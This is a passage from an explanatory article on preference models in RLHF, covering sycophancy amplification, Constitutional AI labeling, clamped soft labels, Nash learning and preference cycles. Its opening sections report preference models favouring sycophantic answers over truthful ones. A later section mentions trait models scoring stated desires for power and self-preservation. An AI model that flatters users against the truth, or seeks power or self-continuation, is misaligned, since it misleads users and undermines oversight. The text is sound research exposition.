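The same PM picked less sycophantic responses when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation. In a harder test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, the response the PM scored highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always favoured the truth.

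Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer a way to make sense of the mixed results. Let g be 1 for a sycophantic response and 0 for any other, and let λ be the weight of the KL penalty. For an ideal policy that maximizes the penalized reward,

change in the rate of sycophancy = Cov(g, exp(r/λ)) / E[exp(r/λ)]

Cov is the covariance and E is the average, both calculated over the *starting* policy's responses. The covariance is positive when sycophantic responses tend to have larger values of exp(r/λ). The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few sycophantic responses with very high scores can matter more than many with low ones. Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, based on each response's rank.

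The effect of a PM therefore depends on what the starting policy tends to write. Sharma and colleagues ran best-of-N on a version of Claude 1.3, while the reinforcement learning results came from training Claude 2 on different prompts. The same PM could reduce sycophancy in one case and increase it in the other, although nobody has shown that this explains their results.

A re-analysis from late 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), also narrows the claim about the human data. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, and the 23 features did not include whether the user was right. The re-analysis used a language model to judge both the user's claims and the responses in 18,060 HH-RLHF comparisons. Crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the remaining 39.6%,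 the two were equally agreeable.

The gap was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 points for invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, where the response should have challenged the user, the overall gap fell to 2.3 points. The pattern is not fully consistent. Contested moral claims had a gap of 14.7 points, and invalid moral claims had a gap of 23.4 points in data from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site.

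These results count against the idea that HH-RLHF's crowdworkers simply liked flattery. They do not contradict the measurements of the Claude 2 PM, but they suggest another way it could have gone wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if users are mostly right, people can reward agreement for good reasons and the model may still learn that agreement in general earns a high score. They examined only the labels and trained no models on them, so they did not test this.

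## Constitutional AI and Nash learning: scoring one response or comparing two

A PM can learn from comparisons that no person made. Anthropic's Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, kept crowdworkers' judgements of helpfulness but had a language model make the judgements of harmlessness. The researchers wrote 16 principles to guide it, one of which asks what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The labeling then went as follows:

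1. An assistant model wrote two responses to a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour.
2. A second language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two responses marked (A) and (B).
3. The researchers took the probabilities that the feedback model gave to the answers "(A)" and "(B)" and rescaled them to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, would become 0.75 and 0.25.
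4. The rescaled probabilities became the training target for that comparison.

They then trained a separate network on 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons. Only this second network is the PM, and it scores one response at a time, as in HH-RLHF.

The feedback model compares two responses using a principle, while the PM scores one response without the other response or the principle in its input. The PM therefore has to learn the average effect of the principles. If half of them led to a target of 0.9 for a pair of responses and the other half to 0.5, the best single prediction would be 0.7. Bai and colleagues found that drawing from 16 principles made the PM noticeably more robust than using a single principle.

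### Soft and clamped labels

A crowdworker's pick is a hard label, with a target of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the other. The feedback model's probabilities are soft labels. If the target for response A is t, and P is the PM's predicted probability that a judge prefers A, then

loss = −t · log P − (1 − t) · log(1 − P)

The loss is lowest when P equals t, so the best-fitting score gap is again the log-odds, log(t / (1 − t)).

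| Target for A | Score gap that fits it |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 1 (hard label) | No finite gap |

Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were already fairly well calibrated. But when the researchers had the feedback model write out its reasoning before answering, it usually committed to one option in the reasoning, so its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. A target of 0.99 requires a very large gap between the two responses' scores.

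The researchers addressed this by clamping the probabilities, so that anything above 60% became 60% and anything below 40% became 40%. Clamping at 20% and 80% had helped slightly, but 40% and 60% helped more. Without clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers based these findings on their qualitative impressions of the responses.

Clamping discards information, since 0.65 and 0.99 both become 0.60. It also makes an AI label count for less than a human one. When two responses have equal scores, a human label pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.5, while a clamped label does so with a strength of 0.1.

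### Whose preferences the PM models

Crowdworkers made the helpfulness comparisons, while a language model made the harmlessness comparisons by applying principles that a few researchers had written, by their own account in a fairly ad hoc way. Bai and colleagues call the model trained on both a "hybrid human/AI PM". The name "preference model" still fits if a preference is a judgement, by a person or a model, that one response is better than another.

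Anthropic's definition is broad enough to allow this. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) define a PM as a model "trained to assign a numerical score to any given action or output" of another AI system. They add that their PMs learn from comparisons, but they don't require those comparisons to come from people.

The researchers trained a "trait PM" to give low scores to five kinds of behaviour, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. A feedback model again compared pairs of responses, using four principles per trait, and the PM then learned to score each response independently. For a second PM, the researchers kept the same questions and responses but replaced the trait principles with nine general ones about the good of humanity. The second PM did nearly as well as the first on some traits, but for insistence on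 having a self-identity, it scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time.

Kundu and colleagues also used 500 comparisons, on which four crowdworkers agreed about the less harmful response, to test the PMs trained on the general principles. These PMs predicted the crowdworkers' choices more accurately than a PM trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. AI labels can therefore produce a PM that matches people's judgements of harm well, at least in cases clear enough for four people to agree.

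General principles leave much of the decision to the feedback model. Under one principle, the model must choose the response that "someone who deeply loves humanity" would prefer, so it has to infer what such a person would want. The researchers consider it a significant drawback that an opaque model settles such questions.

### The preference model in Nash learning

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) uses "preference model" for a model that takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The paper contrasts this with a reward model, which takes one response. Anthropic's PM is a reward model in the paper's terms.

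| Network | What it reads | What it outputs | Anthropic's name | Name in Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler in Constitutional AI | A prompt, a principle and two responses | Probabilities for A and B | Feedback model | Close to a preference model |
| Scorer in Constitutional AI | A prompt and one response | One score | Preference model | Reward model |

Munos and colleagues suggest building a preference model by asking a language model which of two answers it prefers, then refining it on human comparisons. The first step is much like Anthropic's labeling, but Anthropic used the feedback model only to label data, whereas Nash learning uses the pairwise model during reinforcement learning. The policy writes one response, an opponent policy writes another, and the probability that a person prefers the first serves as the reward. Because this preference model also supplies rewards,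 the terms "preference model" and "reward model" here distinguish models by their design rather than their use.

The aim of training is a Nash equilibrium, a term from game theory. Here it means a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy.

### A cycle that single scores cannot express

Munos and colleagues illustrate the advantage of comparing two responses through an example that has three groups of people of equal size and three responses, here called A, B and C. Each group has a firm opinion about one pair of responses and is indifferent about the other two pairs. The table gives the probability that a member of each group makes the stated choice.

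| Choice | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| A over C | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C over B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |

Each response beats one of the other two and loses to the other. To match these preferences, a scalar PM would have to score B above A, A above C, and C above B, which is impossible. If all three pairs are equally common in the training data, the best it can do is give the responses equal scores and predict 50% for every pair. A pairwise model can output 2/3 for the preferred response in each pair.

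When no scores fit every pair, the compromise also depends on which comparisons the PM is trained on. Suppose the data contained no comparisons of B with C. Scores of 0.69 for B, 0 for A and −0.69 for C would fit the other two pairs perfectly, but the PM would predict that people choose B over C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. A pairwise model can also get an unseen pair wrong, but it doesn't have to make one prediction less accurate to make another more accurate.

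The groups in this example are slightly odd, since Group 1 prefers B to A but considers C equal to both. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses an older result, Condorcet's paradox, in which each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one labeler ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The paper includes a proof that scores can reproduce a group's majority choices if and only if those choices are transitive.

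Even without a cycle, Bradley–Terry can get the percentages wrong, because it requires score differences to add up, which the HH-RLHF researchers doubted.

In the three-group example, the Nash equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time. If Group 1 is slightly smaller than the others, A gets the highest score, and a policy that maximizes only the score always chooses A. If Group 1 is slightly larger, that policy always chooses B. The Nash policy changes only slightly in both cases. A strong KL penalty would also make the switch from A to B more gradual, but a weight as small as HH-RLHF's 0.001 would have little effect. At that weight, a score gap of 0.01 would multiply the ratio between two responses' probabilities by about 22,000 in an ideal policy.

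Munos and colleagues think the even mixture better reflects the diversity of human preferences. But it isn't obviously better for individual users, because members of each group get the response they like less half the time.

### How much the second response helps

A scalar PM cannot represent the cycle, but the cycle does not show how much this limitation matters in practice. Munos and colleagues compared policies on a summarization task, using a large language model as the judge, and it preferred their best Nash policy to an ordinary RLHF policy about 60% of the time. They say that a fair comparison is difficult because the two methods rely on different learned models, and that they did not intend to show that either method is superior.

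Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, tested cycles directly. Their General Preference Model reads one response at a time, as Anthropic's PM does, but outputs several numbers. In the simplest version, response i gets two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the log-odds that a judge prefers response i to response j are

aᵢ · bⱼ − bᵢ · aⱼ

If every b equals 1, this is the Bradley–Terry difference aᵢ − aⱼ. With other values, it can represent a cycle. For example, three responses plotted as evenly spaced points around a circle would each beat the next one and lose to the one before.

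On four datasets built to contain cycles, this model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, while a scalar Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. No ranking could have done much better than 63%, because any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at least one of the three pairs wrong.

The advantage was smaller on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The General Preference Model beat the scalar one by 7.4 percentage points when both started from a 2-billion-parameter language model, but by only 1.3 points with 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with each model and had GPT-4-turbo judge the policies' responses against its own. After the last round, policies trained with the General Preference Model wrote longer responses than those trained with the scalar model. Their win rates were higher in all four settings, but lower in all four once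 the benchmark corrected for length.

A single score is also much easier to use. Ranking 16 responses takes 16 scores, but comparing every pair takes 120 judgements, or 240 if the model reads each pair in both orders. Reading both orders can matter because pairwise models' answers depend on which response comes first, as Zhang and colleagues report. Nash learning avoids most of these judgements by comparing each response with only one other. But *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the computation as prohibitive when pairwise models rank many candidates.

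Recent direct comparisons have found that models are modestly more accurate when they take both responses as input. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained scalar and pairwise models for Meta's social chatbots and called both "preference models". On comparisons where three annotators agreed, the scalar models were right about 71% of the time, and the pairwise models were 1.5 to 2 percentage points more accurate. Nie and colleagues still used the scalar scores for reinforcement learning, and used both kinds of model to evaluate the resulting chatbots.

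Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *IRPM* that much of a pairwise model's advantage can come from something other than the second response. They trained three kinds of model from the same 32-billion-parameter language model on the same 21,000 comparisons, then averaged each one's accuracy over two benchmarks.

| Design | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scores one response directly | 71.6% |
| Writes a critique of one response, then scores it | 77.1% |
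| Reads two responses and generates a judgement | 77.7% |

The model that wrote a critique of a single response came within 0.6 points of the pairwise one. In reinforcement learning, it needed eight evaluations for eight responses to a prompt, compared with 32 for RRM, an existing pairwise judge. The policy trained on its scores also did better on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, than the policy trained with RRM.

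### A preference model as an assumption about choices

Some papers, such as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), still use "preference model" in its older statistical sense of a rule for how choices arise. The rule used affects what the fitted numbers mean.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox and colleagues compare two such rules for judges who choose between short stretches of behaviour. The usual rule is that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward, and the alternative is that they prefer the one with less regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible.

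Suppose an agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The agent scores −2 in both clips, so the usual rule predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so the regret rule predicts that 98% of judges will choose the first. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that regret explained a set of human choices better.

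If people do judge by regret, a network trained on their choices learns the "optimal advantage", which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. Unlike a reward, which counts only what happens now, an advantage includes later consequences. A clarifying question from a chatbot might earn little reward but still have the highest advantage, because it leads to a better answer in the next turn.

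Knox and colleagues apply this argument to several chatbot projects, including HH-RLHF, which train the policy to maximize the score of each response separately. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since rewards should add up over a conversation. If the score is an advantage, picking the highest-scoring response at every turn is correct. The training procedure is the same under both interpretations. Their own experiments used small grid worlds, so for chatbots the argument remains a reinterpretation of existing methods.
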